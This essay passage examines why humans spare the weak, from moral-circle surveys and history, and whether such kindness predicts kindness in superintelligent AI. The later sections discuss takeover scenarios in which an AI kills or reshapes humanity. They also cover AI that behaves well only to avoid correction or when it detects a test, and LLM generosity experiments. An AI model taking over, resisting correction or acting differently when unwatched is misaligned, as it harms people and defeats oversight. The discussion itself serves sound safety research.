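*Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduced a questionnaire to measure how far a person's concern extends. It lists 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, villains, animals, plants and parts of the environment. Respondents place each one in an inner circle (3 points), where they feel personally responsible for its welfare, an outer circle (2), the fringes of concern (1) or outside the moral boundary (0), for a total between 0 and 90. Someone who cares strongly about some entities and not at all about the rest can get the same total as someone who cares mildly about all of them. For example, a person who puts 15 entities in the inner circle and excludes the other 15 scores 45, as does a person who puts 15 in the outer circle and 15 on the fringes.

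The score predicts some behaviour. In one study, 89 Australian students could write in support of legal rights for a captive chimpanzee called Tommy. Each extra point on the scale raised the odds that a student would write by about 6%, so a 10-point difference raised them by nearly 80%. But writing a few lines takes little effort. In other studies, people with high scores said they were more willing to donate a kidney or die for others, but the studies didn't test whether they would.

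Crimston and colleagues guessed that moral expansiveness scores might rise with national wealth, because people who have met their own needs can attend to others. Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* with 6,665 mostly young people recruited through universities in 36 countries. National income, prosperity, democracy and homicide rates did not predict the scores. Only about 4% of the variation lay between countries, so a typical country's average was within about three points of the overall average of 46. By comparison, two of Crimston's American samples from the same website differed by ten points.

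These results count against the idea that prosperity widens concern. Buchanan and Powell published an early version of their theory in *Toward a naturalistic theory of moral progress* (2016), before the survey began in 2018, so they could not have fitted it to the results. But university students in poor countries have often grown up in relative safety, and richer countries were overrepresented in the survey. Within each country, people who trusted others more had slightly larger moral circles, as did those who saw a smaller gap between rich and poor. Kirkland and colleagues point out that a large moral circle might make people more trusting, rather than the reverse.

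There are no responses to this questionnaire from 1800, so historical claims rely on indirect evidence. Kirkland and colleagues cite a 10-fold to 50-fold fall in violent deaths in Europe from the Middle Ages to the twentieth century. But states also grew stronger and better at catching murderers, so fear of punishment could explain much of the decline.

Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji (2022) analysed more than seven million tests that Americans took online between 2007 and 2020. The bias people reported when asked directly fell for every group, by 98% for race but only 22% for age. On tests that infer attitudes from reaction times, bias about sexuality fell by 65% and bias about race by 26%, but bias against old and disabled people hardly changed. The test-takers were volunteers, so they may not represent the country. Still, their bias fell at very different rates for different groups,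 which an explanation based on general prosperity would not predict.

### Likeness and the price of kindness

Crimston's respondents cared most about family and friends, followed by their own group, revered people, stigmatised people and members of other groups. Highly sentient animals came next, then the environment, less sentient animals and plants. Villains came last. Apart from villains, the ranking seems to follow likeness and closeness. But relatives and neighbours are also the people best able to return a favour or punish a slight, so the ranking cannot show whether concern depends on likeness and closeness or on that ability.

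History offers better tests of the idea that concern depends on likeness, and the idea often fails them. The Māori who enslaved the Moriori shared their ancestry, and German doctors killed their compatriots. British taxpayers, by contrast, paid for patrols to rescue Africans they would never meet. The treatment of animals is more consistent with the idea, since people usually favour pets over the equally intelligent animals they eat, but closeness explains this preference better than likeness does.

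A simpler explanation is that most people have a little concern for almost everyone, and act on it when doing so requires little sacrifice. Buchanan and Powell's similar "luxury good" theory concerns the circumstances of the person who helps, while this one concerns how much a particular kindness requires that person to give up. A poor man gives up nothing by not kicking a dog, but even a wealthy farmer may find it expensive to give every hen more room.

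How much the powerful would have to give up explains why cruelty laws exempt farming and why India left North Sentinel Island alone but approved a port on Great Nicobar. Branwen applies the same reasoning to the United States, which has not executed anyone for treason or spying in decades. He argues that no modern traitor could expose the country to invasion, as Benedict Arnold might have done when he tried to hand the fort at West Point to the British, and he doubts that the lack of executions shows greater mercy. He expects executions to return if the danger does.

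But kindness does not always depend on how much people must sacrifice. Parents give up years of sleep and income for their children, and the Neanderthals of La Ferrassie seem to have fed a dying man. Nazi Germany killed disabled patients even though sparing them would have required very little sacrifice from other Germans. When sparing the weak requires little sacrifice, they are safer from indifferent people, but this protects them less from people who believe that killing them is right.

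### Beings that people stopped caring about

Branwen's *The Narrowing Circle* disputes that concern has expanded at all. Ancient Greeks and Romans consulted gods about affairs of state and gave them land, animals and art. Families fed their dead ancestors and guarded their graves, whereas modern people have burned Egyptian mummies as fuel and ground them into brown paint. Branwen thinks that believers in moral progress count every group that gained standing but overlook those that lost it, often because they no longer think the excluded beings exist.

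He borrows a distinction from C. S. Lewis that helps sort these cases. Lewis thought that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, not because they had become kinder, just as a man stops setting mousetraps when he thinks his house has no mice. By the same reasoning, people who stop sacrificing to a god they no longer believe in have not become more callous.

Gods and ancestors are also a poor example of the powerless, because worshippers often believed these beings could send famine, illness or defeat. If worshippers lost their respect when they stopped fearing punishment, that supports the punishment explanation.

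Some of the dead did depend on the living. When William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, he paid for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, largely to pray for his soul. Branwen quotes Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, who reports that the college now says two prayers a year for Wykeham. Wykeham could not enforce the bargain. But few of the fellows can still believe that their prayers shorten his time in purgatory, so the decline in prayers is also mainly due to a change of belief.

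Prisoners are a more serious case because nobody doubts that they exist. Branwen cites an American government estimate that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in custody in 2008, although officials had previously confirmed only 935 cases. He reasonably asks whether modern imprisonment is kinder than flogging, but showing that concern for prisoners has shrunk would require a comparison with older prisons, where many inmates died of typhus. Fetuses are harder to use as evidence either way because people disagree about whether they have moral claims. Newborns have clearly gained protection since early Roman law required fathers to kill deformed sons.

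The treatment of farm animals is the strongest evidence that moral concern has narrowed, since these animals can suffer and people confine far more of them than two centuries ago. Many people in rich countries now say they care about animals, yet they pay for much more harm to them than people did then.

Branwen also suggests that concern may be zero-sum, so that one group gains only when another loses. Crimston's data suggest otherwise, because people who gave more concern to some entities generally gave more to others too, though part of this pattern may come from respondents who answer every question generously. Branwen's alternative name, the "shifting circle", fits the record better than steady expansion does. But the end of legal slavery was a real gain for people who could suffer, and the loss of concern for Zeus does not offset that gain.

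### Comparing the explanations

The table compares each prediction with the treatment of the six groups. The entries are judgments about the balance of evidence, and "partly" means that some important cases support the prediction while others contradict it.

| Explanation and prediction | Conquered | Enslaved | Animals | Infants | Old | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment: treatment follows what victims or protectors can do in return | Mostly fits | Partly | Mostly fits | Mostly fails | Partly | Partly |
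| Reasoning and contact: concern follows good arguments and familiarity | Partly | Partly | Mostly fails | Untested | Untested | Partly |
| Safety and prosperity: concern grows when people feel secure | Partly | Partly | Mostly fails | Mostly fits | Mostly fits | Partly |
| Likeness and closeness: people favour those near to or like them | Partly | Partly | Mostly fits | Mostly fits | Partly | Partly |
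| Cheap kindness: people spare the weak where it costs little | Mostly fits | Partly | Mostly fits | Mostly fails | Partly | Partly |

Fear of punishment and kindness that requires little sacrifice produce almost the same pattern of concern, because people can usually profit from harming a group that cannot resist. Neither explains Brazil's protection of the isolated man in Rondônia or Britain's patrols against foreign slave ships. Such cases are the most informative, but they are rare compared with those that both explain.

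The idea that people care more about the powerless when their own lives are safer fits the evidence best for infants and the old, whom people killed or abandoned more often in hard times. It fits worst for animals, because richer people eat more meat. Moral arguments probably helped enslaved people and disabled people, but nobody has a good way to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of the campaign that spread it.

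An explanation's fit with the cases in this table is only weak support for it, because the people who proposed these explanations already knew much of the history. The survey of 36 countries is better evidence in this respect, despite its narrow sample, because the prediction that concern would rise with wealth preceded the results and could have been wrong.

### Missing witnesses and forgotten campaigns

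The strong wrote most of the record, which probably makes them look kinder than they were. Officials drafted the treaties with Native Americans in English, and European travellers described the African villagers whom Leeson studied. In the 1930s American government interviewers recorded the memories of more than 2,000 formerly enslaved people, but most of the interviewers were white Southerners, and many former slaves had reason to be careful about what they said.

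Peoples who were wiped out left few accounts of how they were treated. Some Moriori survived to describe the invasion of their islands, but nobody from the Native communities that disappeared on Hispaniola wrote about their last years. Historians therefore know more about conquests that left survivors, who had often been treated slightly better.

Successful campaigns also attract more attention than failures. If two of ten campaigns for a powerless group succeed, and historians remember both of them but only two of the eight failures, half of the remembered campaigns will have succeeded, although the true rate was one in five. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery and took it to their Quaker meeting. One meeting after another passed it on without acting, and it lay forgotten until 1844, when the abolitionist movement gave people a reason to look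 for it.

Other gaps in the historical record make the strong look worse than they were. Courts and newspapers recorded murders and revolts, but seldom noted that a neighbour had fed a disabled orphan. People who hid runaway slaves had good reason to write nothing down.

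## Whether human kindness to the weak predicts kindness in AI

A pessimist about advanced AI can turn the equal-power hypothesis into a short argument:

1. People refrain from exploiting weaker parties only because somebody would punish them.
2. Nobody could punish a superintelligence.
3. Nothing except punishment would restrain a superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence would therefore exploit humans, or kill them, whenever it gained by doing so.

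The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 is meant to support premise 3, since a machine would presumably need the threat of punishment if even humans do. As stated, premise 1 is false, because Brazil protected the lone man in Rondônia even though nobody could have punished it for abandoning him. The conclusion could still be true, since a machine might lack whatever made the Brazilian officials care.

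Premise 2 is plausible for a single system far ahead of everyone else, but less so for one of several rivals that could punish each other. Premise 3 overlooks that a system might protect people because it cares about them or needs them. Being needed protects people in Thompson's model, but in Mohseni's the need fades as the superintelligence learns to do without them. Once it no longer needs them, their safety depends on whether it cares about them.

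Indifference would probably not be enough to protect humans. Nate Soares, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with current methods, has argued that an indifferent one would still have reasons to do so. It could use the energy in living things, and if it enclosed the sun to collect its light, the Earth would freeze. Having built one superintelligence, people might also build a rival. Soares accepts that horses survived after tractors replaced them because some people liked them, and that an AI that liked having humans around would spare them too. But he doesn't think anyone knows how to build such an AI.

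### A millionth of human resources

In an online exchange with Soares in 2023, Paul Christiano argued that AI might well care about humans a little. By kindness he meant concern for whatever weak agents happen to exist, and he measured it by the share of its resources an agent would spend helping them get what they want. He accepted that people kill cows when it serves another goal, but thought they would not do it for an arbitrarily small gain. He also thought humanity spends much more than a millionth of its resources on what weak creatures want.

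Christiano's figure of a millionth for human kindness is conservative. Spending on animals, roughly estimated earlier at 0.1% of world output, is a thousand times as much, and charities for farm animals alone spend about three millionths of world output. Christiano understood Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI's kindness would be below a trillionth. He found it strange to be so sure that AI would have a million times less kindness than humans, the only minds of this kind that anyone has observed.

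A tiny fraction of an AI's resources could be enough for humans if those resources were enormous. The Earth receives slightly less than half a billionth of the sun's light. An AI that collected all of that light and gave humans a billionth of it could leave them as much as they get now. If it gave them a trillionth, they would have about 0.2% of their present sunlight and would freeze. Christiano also thought that humans would not have to die if the AI was kind enough to give them around a billionth of its resources.

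But an AI that had only just taken over would not yet have the resources of the whole sun. While it was confined to Earth, leaving people their farms and cities would mean giving up a large share of what it had. A slightly kind AI might then treat humans as a slightly kind person treats chickens. Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He objected only to the confident claim that AI would have almost no kindness.

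### Caring in the right way

Soares agreed that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on humans in precisely the right way, they might have an enjoyable future. He doubted that it would choose the right way, because "satisfying preferences" can mean many things. An AI might grant every wish, so that only the most careful people avoided ruining themselves. It might go by what people say they want, by what they choose, or by what they would want if they were wiser. Soares asked whether an AI that satisfied a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up.

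He also denied that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He thought that people who met a young alien civilisation would teach the aliens the meaning of friendship, rather than leave them alone or simply give them what they wanted. A weak wish to help is mixed with stronger wishes about what the other party should become, so an AI that wanted to keep humans around might want to alter them first. Ridge's space travellers, who move an unwilling people to another planet for its own good, are a milder example.

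Christiano answered that most people who saw that the creatures hated their help would try something else. They would ask what the creatures wanted and respect their independence, without first having to solve the philosophy of preferences. He thought a few utilitarians might "help" humans in a way most humans considered as bad as murder, but that this was unusual.

Human history gives some support to both men. Brazil now leaves isolated peoples alone, as Christiano would expect, but only after decades of seeking them out had led to many deaths. British abolitionists wanted to free enslaved people but took little interest in what those people wanted to do with their freedom. People have bred dogs to suit themselves for thousands of years, and most owners would say they love their dogs.

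Christiano conceded that concern for others does not appear in AI automatically, and called this the more important and defensible part of Soares's case. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep humans and warp them instead of killing them, and he gave this a chance of at least one in a thousand. He also accepted that saying everyone would die could be misleading if it left out the possibility that an AI might store people's minds and run them later.

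Oliver Habryka, who joined the exchange, expected that an agent that thought its kindness through would see no reason to favour existing beings over better ones it could create. An AI might then devote its kindness to new creatures it found more appealing than humans.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that behaves well 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% good. They imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty, which would make people live the same excellent day over and over. Another might preserve humanity but alter it, much as a human conservationist might remove the parasites that eat other animals alive. A third might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. These are illustrations, not forecasts, since Yudkowsky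 and Soares doubt that AI would pick up even a distorted concern for humans.

In most of these examples the AI manages people's lives. It would need to understand much less about human values if it gave people some territory and stayed out, because they could then supply their own novelty. Someone made a similar point in the 2023 exchange, asking why a helper afraid of getting an alien's preferences wrong would not just leave the alien alone. The AI would still have to want to leave humans alone more than it wanted to use their land for anything else. But a wider range of AI preferences would meet this condition than would meet the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

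### What one kind species can show

Christiano's argument depends on how much anyone can learn from a single case. Let *q* be the share of capable minds that are at least slightly kind to the weak. Nobody knows *q*, but a person can have an opinion about which values are likely. Statisticians often describe such an opinion with a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). The person's best estimate of *q* is then *a*/(*a* + *b*), and after they observe one kind mind it becomes

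(*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 1)

Suppose Anna and Ben both expect 1% of capable minds to be kind, before considering the human case. Anna's prior for this share is Beta(0.01, 0.99). She is about 87% sure that fewer than one mind in a million is kind, but leaves a small chance that kindness is common. Ben's prior is Beta(1, 99). He is more than 99% sure that the share is below 5%, as if he had examined a hundred minds and found one that was kind.

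| | Estimate before | Estimate after one kind mind |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 1.01/2, or about 50% |
| Ben, Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 2/101, or about 2% |

Anna changes her mind because humans would be very unlikely to have turned out kind if only one mind in a million were. Ben concludes that humans are among the rare kind minds he already expected. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, so the human example cannot settle their disagreement. Christiano reasons more like Anna, since he thinks guesses about all possible minds are too poorly grounded to outweigh even one observation. To side with Ben, someone would need good reasons to think they already knew how rare kind minds are.

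The answer also depends on what counts as kind. Humans meet the standard of spending a millionth of their resources on the weak, but factory farms suggest that they fail the standard of giving the animals they use a decent life. Under that stricter standard, Anna's estimate falls from 1% to 0.5%. Billions of kind people would also not count as billions of independent observations, because all humans share the same evolutionary history.

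People may also be asking whether AI will be kind only because they happen to be kind themselves, in which case their kindness is weak evidence about AI. Christiano replied that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind, whatever the species itself was like. This is a good reply because it applies to kindness but not to art or ice cream, which humans might ask about only because they enjoy them.

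The calculation also assumes that humans and AI systems belong to the same class. If they don't, human kindness is no evidence about AI. Suppose Anna thinks there is only a 10% chance that they share a class. Her estimate for AI is then 0.1 × 50.5% + 0.9 × 1%, or about 6%, and Ben's is 1.1%. According to a participant in a later discussion, Yudkowsky came to expect kindness to be fairly common among evolved creatures but almost absent from AI systems trained with current methods. If so, he would put humans and AI in separate classes.

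### Evolution and training

Human kindness developed among relatives, helpless babies and armed neighbours who could punish a bully. Developers train a language model to predict human writing and then adjust it to give answers that people approve of. They may also reward it for completing tasks, such as writing working code.

Christiano thought that training an AI model was at least as likely to produce kindness as evolution was. A model learns to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward it for appearing kind. Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents of human history that made people kind, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand others. Christiano replied that if so many separate things can cause kindness, other minds will probably have their own causes of it.

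There are several reasons to doubt that human kindness to the weak predicts kindness in AI. Human writing includes slave traders' letters as well as abolitionists' petitions, so a model that can imitate any writer can imitate a cruel one. Soares suspects that people feel one another's pain because the brain uses the same machinery to understand others as to understand itself. An AI with a different design might predict someone's suffering without caring about it. He also thinks an AI might lose its kindness when it examines its own motives. If it noticed that it was kind only to people in front of its camera, it could extend that kindness to everyone else, or it could decide the kindness was a mistake and remove it.

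Christiano found one argument for a difference between humans and AI compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings while people's ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. If kindness often lowers its score, a capable system will eventually find ways to do without it. Whether kindness lowers the score depends on what developers reward, and an AI that earns money for its owner by outbidding or deceiving people may well score better without it.

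Part of the disagreement is about how AI training goes wrong. An AI that learns a distorted version of what its developers wanted may still have some concern for humans, but one that learns an unrelated goal and behaves well only to avoid correction may never develop any.

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition between companies and armies already subjects AI systems to natural selection, which tends to produce selfish and deceptive creatures. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) summarises a reply by Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich, who agree that AI systems meet the basic conditions for selection, because they vary, new versions inherit features from old ones, and some versions do better than others. But they distinguish blind selection from domestication, in which somebody controls reproduction. Breeders have made dogs friendly by not breeding those that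 attack people, and developers similarly decide which AI systems to keep.

Boudry adds that fierce competition does not always make products dangerous, since airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. He accepts that domestication is incomplete, as dogs sometimes bite and cattle resist slaughter. He agrees with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could become ruthless if people let them compete and reproduce without human control.

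Boudry and Friederich give a good reason not to expect selfish AI merely because companies compete, but their comparison with domestication is less reassuring about superintelligence. Breeders control dogs because they are more powerful, and nobody has domesticated anything more capable than humans. In a passage Boudry quotes, Darwin wrote that people can select only for "external and visible characters", so a breeder would miss a dog that bites only when nobody is there. An AI's buyers likewise cannot see how it would behave if it no longer had to please them, whereas airline passengers can avoid a company whose planes crash. Friendliness to a master is also different from kindness to the weak, as many dogs that adore their owners will kill a rabbit.

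### How language models treat weaker beings

Researchers can study how current models treat weaker parties by testing their responses to animals and to people with no power in a game. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) showed 17 language models 1,003 statements, such as one praising a new jacket made of pig leather. The models identified 86% of the statements as speciesist but rated only 34% as morally wrong. They condemned using animals for fur in 49% of cases and for meat in 28%, a pattern similar to Western opinion. More capable models were not consistently more critical.

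Jotautaitė and colleagues also asked models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. On average, the models complied with about 59% of the requests about pigs, cows or chickens, but refused about 95% of those about cats, dogs or dolphins. The models had apparently learned the human distinction between farm animals and favoured ones as they learned language.

On other tests the models differed from people. Seven models expressed less speciesist attitudes than Americans, scoring between 1.8 and 3.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with an American average of about 3.6. But when they had to choose which sinking boat to save, they almost always chose one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, and favoured humans more strongly than adults or children did.

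A third set of questions suggests a reason. The models had to choose between saving a human and a chimpanzee with specified mental abilities. People favoured the human in every case. The models showed no preference when the two had equal abilities, and five of the seven favoured the chimpanzee when its abilities were greater. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models value mental capacity more than species. Such a priority would be fairer to chimpanzees, but it could be bad for humans, who might rank below every advanced AI system. But the questions drew attention to mental capacity, so the models may only have been responding to that emphasis.

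Language models look more generous than humans in the dictator game. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models divide sums of money. Most usually offered an equal split, while human dictators give about 28%. Some often gave away more than half, although one of Alibaba's Qwen models was more selfish. The results depended on trivial details. One of Google's Gemini models gave away much more when the instructions called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". Several models became more generous when Einwiller and colleagues changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation.

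Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, studied the internal activity of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model gave away 46.4% of the money by default, 49.1% when told to be generous, and 22.1% when told to be selfish. They identified patterns of activity that differed between the generous and selfish versions. Altering these patterns directly while the model was running changed how much it gave, even though its instructions stayed the same.

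The same change affected the model in other games, including one in which a player decides how much money to entrust to somebody who may not return any. The model normally handed over 16.4%. It gave 43.2% when Zhang and colleagues pushed its activity towards generosity, and 2.8% when they pushed it towards selfishness. The model's giving therefore has an internal cause that applies to more than one game, which its answers alone could not show. But whoever controls the model can reduce its generosity as well as increase it.

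*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering gave more in the dictator game after the experimenters induced sadness. The effect on other models was weaker and less consistent.

None of these answers passes the test for care, because the models give up nothing. A language model cannot spend ten dollars, and no stranger gets less if the model keeps the money. Even human players behaved less consistently in the ultimatum game when the money was imaginary. The answers show what a model has learned to say about sharing, which may matter once it controls a real budget, but the 46.4% figure does not measure how much it would sacrifice.

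### Attempts to train compassion

Training can make a model more considerate towards animals, at least for a while. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) wrote 26 questions to test whether a model identifies harm to animals and suggests ways to reduce it. They trained some copies of a small Llama model on about 3,000 artificial documents, such as policy reports, that linked concern for animals with good results. They trained other copies on a similar number of sample questions with compassionate answers. The copies trained on documents scored about 77%, against 40% for those trained on sample answers.

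The comparison was uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. The advantage also shrank when Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave both kinds of model ordinary training unrelated to animals. It was 6.2 percentage points after 2,500 examples (47.9% against 41.7%) and 0.5 points after 5,000 (52.2% against 51.7%). Companies use far more ordinary training than this, though they could also use many more documents about compassion.

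Training on documents about animals seems to have made the model more compassionate towards humans as well. The documents never mentioned people, yet the model did better on questions about human welfare than a model trained on documents about urban density, and the difference remained after some further training. If larger models behave the same way, concern for the weak may be a general disposition that developers can strengthen. So far the evidence comes from one small model and a short test that another language model marked. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) point out in a summary of the study that the same method could teach a model bad values.

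The documents were written to avoid saying that anyone ought to care about animals, and they described concern for welfare as a way to get more efficiency and innovation. A model trained on them may have learned to be kind because kindness is useful, which is a reason based on need rather than care. A farmer who gives his hens more room because they lay more eggs will stop if a cheaper cage works better. A fairer test of care would be to ask the model to help animals when the documents' promised benefits were clearly absent.

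Training AI systems to cooperate with each other may have a similar weakness. If every partner can repay help or retaliate, the systems may learn only to reciprocate, which would give them no reason to spare humans who could do neither. One suggestion is to include partners that can never do either, such as simulated animals, so that the systems have to learn to treat them well without getting anything back.

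### The Shepherd Test

No established test measures how a powerful AI treats weaker ones. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) propose one in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, but they have not run it. They call it the Shepherd Test, because shepherds protect their flock and sometimes kill part of it. They imagine a household robot that shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that often breaks down and a simulated pet that needs charging. The household robot earns rewards only for keeping the home clean, safe and efficient, so researchers could see whether it helps the others when helping does not improve its score.

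Bouneffouf and colleagues would score the stronger system from 0 to 1 on how far it uses the weaker ones for its own goals, controls them, cares for them without direct benefit, and puts its own survival first. To pass, it must score well above 0.5 on use, control and survival, and its care score must fall between a lower and an upper limit, so a system that looked after the weak devotedly and never exploited them would fail.

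This makes sense as a way to recognise a system that behaves like a dominant species, since humans love some animals and eat others. It makes less sense as a safety test, although Bouneffouf and colleagues also hope that a system that passed would avoid domesticating humans. They say the system should be able to justify its conduct morally, but their formula does not score this. The score for care would be more useful on its own, especially if helping the broken toy took time or power that the robot needed for its rewarded work.

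### Good behaviour under supervision

A language model today has less power than its developers, who can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. Its good behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what a much more powerful system would do. Likewise, offers in the Leiden experiment did not reveal which students were self-interested until the recipient lost most of his power.

This problem can arise even if a model is not scheming. Developers adjust a model until it behaves well in the situations they test, but very different internal causes could produce that behaviour. One model might be considerate to anyone who can suffer, and another only to whoever is giving it instructions. Both would be polite to a customer, but they might treat people very differently once nobody could instruct them.

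Jotautaitė and colleagues warn that recent reasoning models might also recognise when they are being tested and give less speciesist answers than they would in ordinary use. Psychologists' questionnaires are probably in the training data, so models may have learned which answers look ethical.

Bad behaviour under supervision is more informative than good behaviour, because a system that mistreats the weak while its developers are watching is unlikely to improve when they stop. Researchers can make the tests harder by hiding that a situation is a test, giving the system something to lose by helping, and using weaker parties that cannot repay it or complain. They can also look for the internal causes of its choices, as Zhang and colleagues did. But they cannot safely test how a system would behave if it had so much power that nobody could correct it.
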